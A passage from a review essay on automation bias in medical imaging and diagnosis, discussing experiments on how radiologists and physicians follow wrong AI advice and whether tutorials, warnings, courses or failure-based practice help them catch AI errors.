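An earlier eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), was more encouraging, with radiologists detecting breast cancer more accurately when they had AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which the researchers saw as a more efficient search. Taib's results suggest that this efficiency has a drawback. If readers look less at the areas the AI leaves unmarked, they will do better when it marks the cancer and worse when it doesn't, so their overall accuracy depends on how often it misses a cancer.

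Alberdi's group had found a similar loss in 2004 with older mammogram software. Bernstein and colleagues report that in this study, readers without the software identified 46% of the cancers it had missed, and a separate group who used it identified 21%. The loss was between 18 and 32 percentage points in Alberdi's experiment, in Taib's and in each of Bernstein's three AI sessions. All three research groups studied small sets of selected cases, but the losses are notably similar across two decades and several kinds of software.

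A much larger experiment on chest X-rays, published in 2024, happens to include one case of this kind. It involved 220 US doctors, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each doctor read eight X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two X-rays chosen at random for each doctor. One X-ray showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach has pushed up into the chest. Of the doctors whose AI advice correctly identified the hernia, 149 of 170 (88%) gave the right diagnosis, compared with only 10 of 48 (21%) of those whose advice was that the X-ray was normal.

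The doctors had all opened the hernia X-ray before they saw the AI's advice, so they could form their own opinion first, unlike readers with a triage tool. But nobody recorded how many would have recognised the hernia unaided, so the drop from 88% to 21% is ambiguous in the same way as Dratsch's figures.

### False alarms

The evidence on false alarms is less consistent. Bernstein's radiologists ordered many more unnecessary CTs when the label was "Abnormal". In the 2024 experiment, 151 of 164 doctors (92%) recognised that the one normal X-ray was normal when the AI also classified it as normal, but only 17 of 56 (30%) did when the AI reported pneumonia. By contrast, Taib and colleagues found that readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it on the 14 cancer-free mammograms that the software had wrongly marked.

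The scores attached to the marks may explain part of this. On one cancer-free mammogram shown by AuntMinnie, the software marked three regions and gave them suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A reader already worried about a region might be reassured by a score of only 35%. A reader who sees only the word "Abnormal", or a triage flag without a score, doesn't get that reassurance.

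Readers might also find it easier to reject a mark than a label, because a mark gives them a specific spot to inspect. Bernstein's results count against this explanation, since the false-alarm rate was still 80.5% in the session with boxes.

Alternatively, Taib's readers may have become less inclined to call women back for further tests between the first round, which was always the one without AI, and the second. That change would have led them to find fewer cancers and clear more healthy women whatever the software showed, and they did both when the software was wrong. A control group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have shown whether this happened. Bernstein's experiment also put the session without AI first, but a general shift could not explain its results. The radiologists ordered fewer CTs when the AI called a cancer normal and more when it called a clear X-ray abnormal,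 so their decisions shifted towards the AI's in both cases.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares second readers who read after an AI with second readers who read after a radiologist. In this double-reading experiment, two readers assessed each mammogram and the second reader's verdict was final. As a first reader, the AI wrongly flagged 28.5% of cancer-free mammograms, against an average of 15.5% for the radiologists. After the second reading, the false-alarm rates were 20.5% and 16.4%, so the second readers had removed many, but not all, of the AI's extra false alarms. They also found fewer cancers after the AI (85.2%) than after a radiologist (90.7%), although as first readers the AI and the radiologists had almost the same sensitivity.

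Readers may also be more sceptical of AI in live screening. DOTmed reports that a Stockholm hospital recalled only 4.6% of women whom only the AI had flagged.

### Boxes, explanations and records

In Bernstein's experiment, radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes (20.7%) than in the comparable session without them (33.0%). This is surprising, because these cancers were labelled normal and had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes made the abnormal X-rays quicker to read, which left radiologists more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times. The difference is also only two or three readings out of 20.

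False alarms were more common when the radiologists believed that the AI's result would stay in the file (86.0%) than when they believed it would be deleted (80.5%). The researchers attribute this to people hesitating to contradict an AI when there is a record of the disagreement. The difference was statistically significant but again amounts to about two readings, this time out of 40. If the effect is real, it matters for triage, because a hospital's system may keep a log of which scans the tool flagged.

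The 2024 experiment on chest X-rays compared two kinds of explanation. Some doctors saw boxes around the regions on which the AI based its diagnosis. The others saw the patient's X-ray next to a typical example of the disease the AI had named, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The experiment had no group without an explanation.

| Doctors who gave the right diagnosis | Boxes on the X-ray | Comparison with a typical example |
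|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made only a small difference that could easily be due to chance, and neither kind of explanation came close to protecting doctors from the AI's errors. The boxes also led doctors to accept the AI's advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. Doctors spent about four seconds less considering advice with boxes, but did not rate it as clearly more useful. They spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice, so a hospital could not have spotted doctors' mistakes from the time they took.

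Radiologists rated the AI's wrong advice as less useful than its right advice by 1.23 points, on a scale from −4 to 4, while the gap for the other doctors was only 0.39 points. The radiologists' lower rating of the wrong advice is a start towards calibrated trust.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Researchers can say that a reader followed wrong advice only if they know the advice was wrong. In most of these experiments, they checked it against a biopsy, another scan or years of follow-up. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much can change when the truth is less certain.

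One study tested 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training, so its error rates are weak evidence about radiologists. The students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with AI and once without, 28 days apart. Judged by the labels in the public dataset that supplied the X-rays, the AI was wrong on 15 of the 50 (30%) and raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. When the AI was wrong, the students' final answer agreed with it 52% of the time.

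A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the X-rays again without seeing the original labels, and judged 23 of the 50 to be borderline. On the other 27, the AI raised the students' accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis, and the students agreed with the AI's errors 35% of the time. Although the students' answers stayed the same, the type of error they accepted also depended on how the researchers handled the borderline X-rays. When the researchers left these out, every accepted error was a missed case of arthritis, but when they counted them as healthy, 247 of the 354 accepted errors were false alarms.

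The three graders often disagreed before they discussed the cases, so the new grades were not necessarily better than the old ones. Bleeding on a head CT is usually easier to establish than early arthritis, but experts can still disagree about a faint bright spot. A hospital that tests its radiologists on a triage tool's errors should settle the answers for such scans beforehand and report the doubtful ones separately.

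The same problem affects experiments with small planted errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, so the errors were plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that readers followed the altered advice in about one-third of cases, in what appears to be the same experiment. Some of those readers may have made a serious mistake, but others may have accepted a rating that a competent colleague could have given.

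### Does experience protect readers?

Dratsch's experiment and a 2026 experiment with trainees both compared readers with different levels of experience, but their results were quite different. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 15 fictional breast cases to 20 radiology residents. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging. Each case was a written report without images, accompanied by an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half of the estimates were misleading, by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents had to choose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening a year later.

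The table combines these results with the figures for Dratsch's three groups from the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
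| Atman: early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Atman: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.3 |

In both experiments the more experienced readers resisted wrong advice better. But Atman's advanced residents, with at most five years of training, were hardly affected, while Dratsch's most experienced group, with more than 15 years on average, lost almost half their accuracy. Years of practice can't explain that difference, which probably comes from the tasks. Atman's residents read a report that already described the lesion, so they only had to decide what it meant, and a misleading estimate often contradicted the report. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row.

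It is also unclear whether longer training or the breast placement protected Atman's advanced residents, since all of them had both. If it was the placement, a hospital should give more weight to a reader's practice with the particular type of scan than to their total years of experience. A senior radiologist who rarely reads head CTs might then be as vulnerable to AI errors as a trainee.

The advanced residents' trust was also better calibrated. On a scale of 1 to 5, their median confidence was 5 in the sound AI estimates and 1 in the misleading ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the early residents. Even when residents put a case in the correct BI-RADS category despite a misleading estimate, they followed the AI's wrong recommendation on what to do next 19.4% of the time.

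Early residents' accuracy fell most when the AI underestimated the risk of a cancer. For cancers, they chose the right next step in 23 of 25 readings when the estimate was sound and in 12 of 25 when it was misleading. For benign cases, where misleading estimates were too high, their score fell from 19 of 25 to 12 of 25, but this drop could be due to chance. Advanced residents handled cancers well with either kind of estimate (22 and 24 of 25).

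Taib's study is a reason not to extend this result to missed findings in general. Its readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still overlooked many more cancers when the software did not mark them. The study had no junior group for comparison, so experience may have helped somewhat. Their experience was also in reading mammograms, and Hall notes that they had little practice with AI. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, pointed out that the same readers handled the false alarms with good judgement.

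Experience seems to help with false alarms in other settings too. Atman and colleagues describe an experiment on brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in which false AI marks made all readers more suspicious. The marks strongly influenced inexperienced radiologists but misled highly experienced neuroradiologists into fewer false diagnoses.

Research in pathology points in the same direction. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. They abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Experts with more experience or more confidence in their own ability depended less on the AI. That would protect them from its errors but could also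 lead them to ignore good advice, and the AI improved performance overall.

Experience probably helps most when the reader has something specific to judge, such as a mark on an image or a lesion described in a report. An unflagged head CT has no such mark or description, so the reader has to find any bleeding themselves before they can disagree with the tool.

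## Does explaining the tool beforehand change how clinicians use it?

The cheapest remedy for the mistakes seen in those experiments is to explain the tool to clinicians before they use it. A hospital could offer a short tutorial, a longer course or a one-line warning on the screen. Any of these could change what clinicians know about the tool, or how much they say they trust it, without changing the decisions they make with it, which are what affect patients.

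### A tutorial on lung-nodule software

In the experiment most relevant to radiology, Ewals and colleagues tested 20 Dutch radiologists and trainees with lung-nodule software. They first taught the participants about the software using three example scans, which showed clear cancers, false marks and nodules the software had missed. Half took an informative tutorial, which explained the software's abilities and common mistakes step by step. The other half took a reflective tutorial, which added four questions about what the software could do and gave feedback on the answers.

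Each participant then read seven more scans. For each scan they reported the nodules they saw, the chance of cancer and the follow-up they would advise, first alone and then with the software's output. Half also saw a short description of each nodule (its diameter, solidity, margin and location) that appeared to explain the software's classification. Combining the two kinds of tutorial with the two kinds of output gave four groups of only five readers each.

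The tutorials improved knowledge, with the average score on the 11-question mental-model test rising from 5.7 to 8.6. Both tutorials produced a significant gain, and the reflective one was not significantly better. Reading the seven scans with the software didn't raise scores any further, so a department can't assume that radiologists will learn a tool's weaknesses by using it. Some of the gain may have come from answering the same questions twice, since there was no untaught group for comparison, but repetition seems unlikely to explain all of an increase of nearly three points.

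Average trust did not change significantly. It fell only among those who saw the nodule descriptions, and only after they had read the seven scans (p = 0.02). Some of these participants had noticed that the software gave different chances of cancer to nodules with similar descriptions. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the loss of trust may have been appropriate, since the software could be inconsistent. However, two expert radiologists had written the descriptions, although the participants believed the AI had produced them. The participants were therefore judging the software partly by explanations that did not reflect how it worked, and it may have responded to features of the image that the descriptions left out.

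As for decisions, the radiologists made fairly few changes after seeing the output:

| Part of the report | Readings changed (of 140) | Most common change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 27 | Added nodules (23) |
| Chance of cancer | 32 | Raised it (24) |
| Follow-up advice | 12 | Advised earlier follow-up (8) |

The radiologists had many chances to change their reports, because the software and the unaided radiologist had found exactly the same nodules in only 26 of the 140 readings. The number of readings with correct follow-up advice rose from 94 to 100, because seven of the changes corrected a mistake and one introduced a mistake. Neither the type of tutorial nor the descriptions significantly affected how often radiologists changed their reports.

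Tutorials could still affect decisions despite that result. The experiment compared two tutorials with each other, so the groups would have looked alike if both had improved decisions equally. The researchers also chose a sample size to detect a large difference, such as radiologists using the AI's recommendations in 30% of readings after one tutorial and 10% after the other, so they might have missed a smaller one. All seven scans came from patients with lung cancer. Earlier follow-up was appropriate for these patients, so a radiologist who had become too willing to act on the software's marks would have seemed to be using it well.

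The software also made radiologists more confident. Their confidence in the nodule count changed in 82 readings and rose in 75 of those. Ewals and colleagues attribute this to the reassurance of a second check, whether or not the radiologist agreed with it. In their experiment, the reassurance came after the radiologist had searched the scan, but with a triage tool, the absence of a flag could reassure a reader before the search begins.

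The participants wanted to know which scans the developers had used to train and test the software and how they had established the right answers. They also found the predictive values on the screen hard to interpret. Their comments suggest that a better tutorial would cover all three. The software rated its malignant classifications "high confidence" when 38% of them were correct, and "low confidence" when 25% were. Ewals and colleagues suggest that a small bar graph alone might work better, but a bar showing high confidence next to a prediction that is wrong more often than right could easily mislead. For a triage tool, stating how many flags in ten are correct might be clearer.

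### Warnings about AI errors

A warning takes much less time than a tutorial. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with 616 university students and online volunteers. None of the experiments was designed for clinicians. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells. They classified 60 pictures with a simulated AI, then 25 more without it.

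The AI was wrong on ten of the first 60 pictures, and those ten all had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. It got the first ten pictures right, which gave a good first impression. Anyone who looked carefully could see the errors, and people working without AI rarely made them. A warning should be more useful here than on a head CT, where a reader may struggle to see a bleed that the tool missed.

In the first experiment, one group was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. The second experiment replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third experiment repeated that warning and added a group who worked without AI throughout. The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of picture that the AI got wrong.

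| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warned, but never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

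Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasizing the error rate protects people better than emphasizing accuracy. The averages in the first experiment fit that conclusion, but the difference between the two groups was far from statistically significant. The only clear difference was between people told "20% wrong" and people given no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. Vicente and Matute also cite experiments by Kim and Song, in which information about an AI's performance made people less likely to accept its recommendations, however the researchers worded it.

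The general warning worked in the second experiment but not in the third, where warned participants made almost as many errors as the others while the AI was on. Across the two experiments combined, the error rate was roughly 24% with a warning and 32% without one. A warning may therefore help a little, but people who had never seen the AI's advice made these errors only 4% of the time.

After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning still made its mistakes more often than people who had never used it. Warned participants did not differ significantly from those who had never used it, which Vicente and Matute take as evidence that the warning protected them. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other either, so the evidence for a lasting benefit is weak. The habit of repeating the AI's errors seems to be real and extends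 beyond laypeople. Vicente et al. (2025) gave a similar task to 86 medical students, and those who had worked with a faulty AI kept making its errors after it was gone.

The participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy show that knowing how often an AI is wrong can do little to help people spot its errors. In the first experiment, the AI was wrong on about 17% of pictures. People given no figure estimated 22%, those told "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and those told "80% correct" estimated 35%. The group given no figure had the most accurate estimate but followed the wrong advice most often. They knew roughly how often the AI failed, but not on which pictures. Similarly, a radiologist who knows that a triage tool misses one bleed in ten still doesn't know which unflagged scans contain a bleed.

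Trust was somewhat more closely related to behaviour. In all three experiments, participants who followed more of the wrong advice also said they trusted healthcare AI more, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.42. But they answered that question after the task, so it is unclear whether trust made them follow the AI or following it made them more inclined to say they trusted it.

In the first experiment, warnings did not stop people from following good advice, since all three groups did about equally well on the pictures where the AI was right. But Vicente and Matute mention work by Gaba and colleagues in which a bias warning reduced people's trust in a fair model. A hospital should therefore warn about the errors its tool is known to make, such as missing thin bleeds against the skull, and avoid a general caution that applies equally to good and bad tools.

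### Doctors who have taken an AI course

In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The training covered what the models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

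One group of 22 physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians in both groups could ignore the recommendations and use conventional resources instead. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Three assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

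| Outcome | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the physicians did equally well on the three sound cases, their reasoning score on the faulty ones must have fallen by about 28 points. Twenty hours of instruction, which covered critical evaluation and may have included practice in it, did not fully protect these doctors from wrong advice.

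The trial can't show whether the course helped, however, because everyone had taken it. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap reflects help from good advice, as in Dratsch's experiment. That help can be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, 58 trained physicians completed up to six written cases each. Those with access to a language model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points.

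By that measure, the drop on faulty cases in the later trial could be mostly due to the lack of useful advice. The match between 28 and 27.5 points may be a coincidence, since the trials tested different doctors under different conditions. But Qazi and colleagues had no group working unaided, so they can't establish that wrong advice left the physicians worse off than no advice.

The earlier trial also taught all its participants beforehand and randomised only their access to the model. The 27.5 points therefore measure the model's value to trained doctors, although the trial's report presents the result as evidence of a critical need for AI education. The one result that bears on the training itself is that the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it, so they evidently left some of its good advice unused. A course that only made doctors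 more suspicious of AI could have made that problem worse.

To test whether a course improves decisions, researchers would have to assign some clinicians to take it and others to wait, then give both groups the same cases with a mix of right and wrong advice. For a triage tool, the participants should be radiologists, and the cases should include bleeds that the tool failed to flag. Neither of the Pakistani trials used medical images.

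### Asking clinicians to judge each case

Knowing a tool's average error rate is of limited use for judging whether it is wrong about a particular scan. One remedy is to ask clinicians to consider that question for every case. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 current or former members of a Japanese university's department of general medicine, most of them physicians early in their careers. Each physician read 20 medical histories that patients had entered on a tablet, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half of the lists included the correct diagnosis. The physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses.

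Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they believed the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list. They received no feedback and were not told how accurate the AI was. Their own diagnoses were correct in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the ten physicians who were not asked this question. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few participants the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

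The physicians judged the list correctly in 123 of 200 cases, or 61.5%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 50%, and they came fairly close to doing that:

| | Correct diagnosis on the list (100 judgements) | Correct diagnosis not on the list (100 judgements) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician believed it was there | 87 | 64 |
| Physician believed it was missing | 13 | 36 |

They could therefore tell good lists from bad ones to some extent, but still believed nearly two-thirds of the bad ones. When asked afterwards, they expected the AI to be 72.5% accurate on average, compared with 45% in the other group. This difference was not significant either, but it is a reason not to assume that asking people to judge an AI will make them more sceptical.

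Sakamoto and colleagues also found that physicians made the right diagnosis in 54.5% of the cases in which they had judged the list correctly, and in 20.8% of the others. After adjustment for how common the disease was, how typical the symptoms were, and the physician's sex and experience, a correct judgement was associated with 5.9 times the odds of a correct diagnosis. Learning to judge AI better may improve doctors' diagnoses, but there are at least two other explanations for this association.

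First, recognising the disease makes both tasks easy. A physician who recognises appendicitis can write it down and can also check whether it is on the list. In that case, the diagnosis leads to the correct judgement, not the other way round. Adjusting for common diseases and typical symptoms only partly deals with this, because a particular physician may still not recognise a textbook case.

The second explanation is that the lists physicians judged correctly usually included the right diagnosis. This was true for 87 of the 123 correct judgements (71%) but only 13 of the 77 wrong ones (17%), and the adjusted analysis did not account for it. Suppose that judging the list had no effect, and that physicians diagnosed 65% of cases correctly when the list included the right diagnosis and 18% when it didn't. These invented figures reproduce the group's overall accuracy of 41.5%. They would also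 produce an accuracy of 51% after correct judgements and 26% after wrong ones, which is most of the gap that Sakamoto and colleagues observed.

The comparison between the two groups avoids both problems, because physicians were randomly assigned to answer the extra question or not. It showed no benefit from adding the question. The physicians may have needed evidence on which to base their judgement, and Sakamoto and colleagues note that they provided no material or warning to help.

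A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, did provide such evidence. Its 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. This second group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

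Physicians in both groups had already had AI training, so the signals added a benefit that training had not provided. The traffic light probably accounts for most of the improvement, because it was the only part that differed between sound and faulty advice, but the trial did not test the two parts separately. The light amounts to a second opinion from other models, so physicians could have improved by trusting those models without examining the case more closely. The light would fail whenever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

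A triage tool could offer something similar by warning that a scan is blurred, or that the patient has had surgery that tends to cause software errors. On an unflagged scan, such a warning would give the reader a specific reason to search more carefully, whereas a green light might make the reader rely more on the absence of a flag.

### What European law asks of hospitals

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act treats knowledge of AI systems as a safeguard. According to Vicente and Matute's summary, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' strengths and limits, interpret their output correctly and remain aware of the human tendency to rely on them too much. Vicente and Matute add that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills it requires.

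Article 4 of the Act sets a separate duty on AI literacy. As adopted in 2024, it required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, taking into account their training and the setting in which they would use the system. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a hospital should check the current wording before relying on the 2024 version. The 2024 wording did not require organisations to test how staff perform when the AI is wrong. A radiology department could offer a tutorial like the one in the Dutch experiment as a step towards literacy, but it would still have to test its radiologists on cases the tool gets wrong to find out whether they catch more errors after the tutorial.

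## Does practice on cases where the AI fails make clinicians check more?

A department that tests its radiologists on scans its triage tool got wrong could also use those scans for teaching. A radiologist who overlooks an unflagged bleed in a practice session learns how easily that happens, and no patient is harmed. Some of the clearest controlled evidence that such practice changes behaviour comes from engineering students supervising machinery, so applying it to head CTs requires care.

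### The spacecraft experiments

In the life-support simulation that Bahner and colleagues used, five automatic subsystems keep the oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions in a spacecraft cabin within set limits. Occasionally a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, and an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. The student sends a repair order, which takes a minute and works only if the diagnosis was right. Meanwhile, the student must record one reading every minute and click a symbol that appears about once a minute without warning. These side tasks compete for attention, much as phone calls do in a radiology department.

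The aid can fail to raise an alarm when something breaks, so the student has to notice the fault unprompted, or it can raise an alarm but indicate the wrong fault.

In an experiment published in 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper showed some students wrong diagnoses from a diagnostic aid during training and only told others that the aid might fail. According to Bahner and colleagues, the students who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But an exploratory analysis suggested that they looked at the readings no more often than the others when the aid showed no alarm.

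Bahner's group then tried the opposite training. All the students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned them all that it could fail and told them to check it. For about half the students, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the rest, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. These students recorded the faults they noticed and received feedback after each 20-minute unit, so anyone who overlooked a missed alarm found out.

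The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

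The groups were very small. The percentages for the first missed alarm correspond to about 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. Even so, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

By the second missed alarm, the students who had only received a warning now did almost as well as the others. Bahner and colleagues see this as a direct effect of experiencing a failure. If they are right, the warned students learned about as much from one missed alarm during the test as the other group had from two in training. In a hospital, a radiologist would have to overlook a bleed to learn the same lesson. Even then they might not learn it, because an overlooked bleed does not become apparent as quickly as an overlooked fault did in the test, where a reading soon went far outside its limits.

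It is less clear how the training worked. Students who caught the first missed alarm had not checked significantly more than those who overlooked it, which doesn't support the obvious explanation that meeting missed alarms led students to open more readings and therefore catch more faults. But with so few students, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real link. What students look for when they open a reading may also matter more than how often they open one.

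### Each failure taught a separate habit

Practice with missed alarms had no measurable effect on how students handled the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened a similar share of the readings needed to check a diagnosis, and the 74% of students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis were split almost equally between the groups.

The two experiments suggest that people who see one function fail learn to check that function but don't change how they check the other. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function. They also see this narrow effect as partly a good sign, because a user who can tell a tool's reliable functions from its unreliable ones is close to having calibrated trust.

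The evidence for this separation is weaker than the evidence for the training effect. A finding of "no difference" among 23 students doesn't rule out a modest difference, and the matching result from 2006 was exploratory. Bahner and colleagues also cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which distrust of one function of a system spread to others.

For a triage tool, a missed alarm corresponds to an unflagged scan with bleeding. A wrong diagnosis corresponds most closely to a false flag, because in both cases the user has to examine the evidence before accepting a specific claim. The match isn't exact, because every alarm in the 2008 test followed a real fault, whereas a false flag marks a scan with no bleeding. Still, a department that trains its radiologists only on false flags has no good reason to expect them to search unflagged scans more carefully. A practice set should therefore include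 both missed bleeds and false flags.

These experiments don't show how narrow the learning is within one type of failure. A radiologist who has practised on thin layers of blood that the tool missed might search all unflagged scans more thoroughly, or might look harder only along the inside of the skull.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both problems, automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The review also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The spacecraft experiments seem to contradict both claims.

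If "prevented" means "eliminated", the review's claim is consistent with these results, since 18.2% of the students who had experienced missed alarms still overlooked the next one and most of them followed the wrong diagnosis. If the claim is that training makes no difference, the drop from 80% to 18.2% is strong evidence against it, because the review counts omission errors among the results of automation bias.

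The students who only received a warning practised on ten faults that the aid handled perfectly, and 80% of them then overlooked its first miss. Practising with a tool that always works teaches people to expect it to work. The other group had the same amount of practice but saw the aid fail twice, so their result doesn't contradict the claim that "simple practice" is not enough.

There is also some evidence that experiencing an aid's failures reduces commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that 4.5% of engineering students followed a wrong diagnosis if the aid had already given them one, compared with 20.4% of those receiving their first.

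Training can reduce automation bias, at least in the short term and in laboratories, but it probably won't eliminate it. According to the review, complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and automation bias depends on similar processes. Practice with AI failures may change what a radiologist expects of an unflagged scan, but it doesn't reduce the number of scans to read or the interruptions, so the benefit could well be smallest on the busiest shifts.

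### Medical trainees who learned with AI

In *Tool and tutor?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues ran two much larger experiments with 576 medical trainees at a teaching hospital in China. All were beginners in radiology learning to tell cancerous from benign lung nodules on CT. The software outlined the nodule and estimated the probability that it was malignant, but it was not a triage tool.

After an hour's lecture, the trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. One version showed the AI's outline, probability and measurements on each case. In the other, the same instructor taught the same cases without them. The trainees then classified 30 new scans, half of them cancers. The AI classified 25 correctly, and its five errors were real mistakes rather than ones planted for the study. He and colleagues told the trainees who used the AI that it could be wrong. The workshop taught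 diagnosis, with no reported practice in catching the AI's errors, so it differs from the training in the spacecraft experiments.

In the first experiment, 336 trainees formed four equal groups.

| AI in the workshop | AI during the 30 test cases | Correct diagnoses | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | about 79% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | about 71% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | about 75% |
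| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | about 83% |

Trainees who learned with AI were more accurate afterwards, with or without its help. But trainees who first used the AI during the test missed about one more of the 15 cancers than those who never had it. They also avoided many false alarms, so their overall accuracy still rose. Those who had AI at both stages did not miss more cancers. He et al. conclude that using AI at both stages reduced missed cancers as well as false alarms, but the increase in cancers found, compared with having no AI at all, was not statistically significant. Even this group's average accuracy was slightly below the AI's own 83.3%.

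The comparison that matters most for checking is between the two groups who used AI during the test.

| | No AI in the workshop | AI in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 22.8% | 15.5% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was wrong | 66.7% | 65.5% |

Learning with the AI made trainees more willing to accept its correct answers but did not help them catch its errors. The greater acceptance is useful, since rejecting good advice also harms patients, but practice on failures should improve error detection. The second row is also based on only five scans, so a different five could have given a different result.

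He and colleagues nevertheless argue that the workshop helped trainees judge when to overrule the AI. They base this on a second analysis, in which they counted the AI's answer as malignant only when it gave a probability of at least 95%. With this cutoff, trainees who had learned with AI disagreed with its wrong answers 81.2% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the other trainees.

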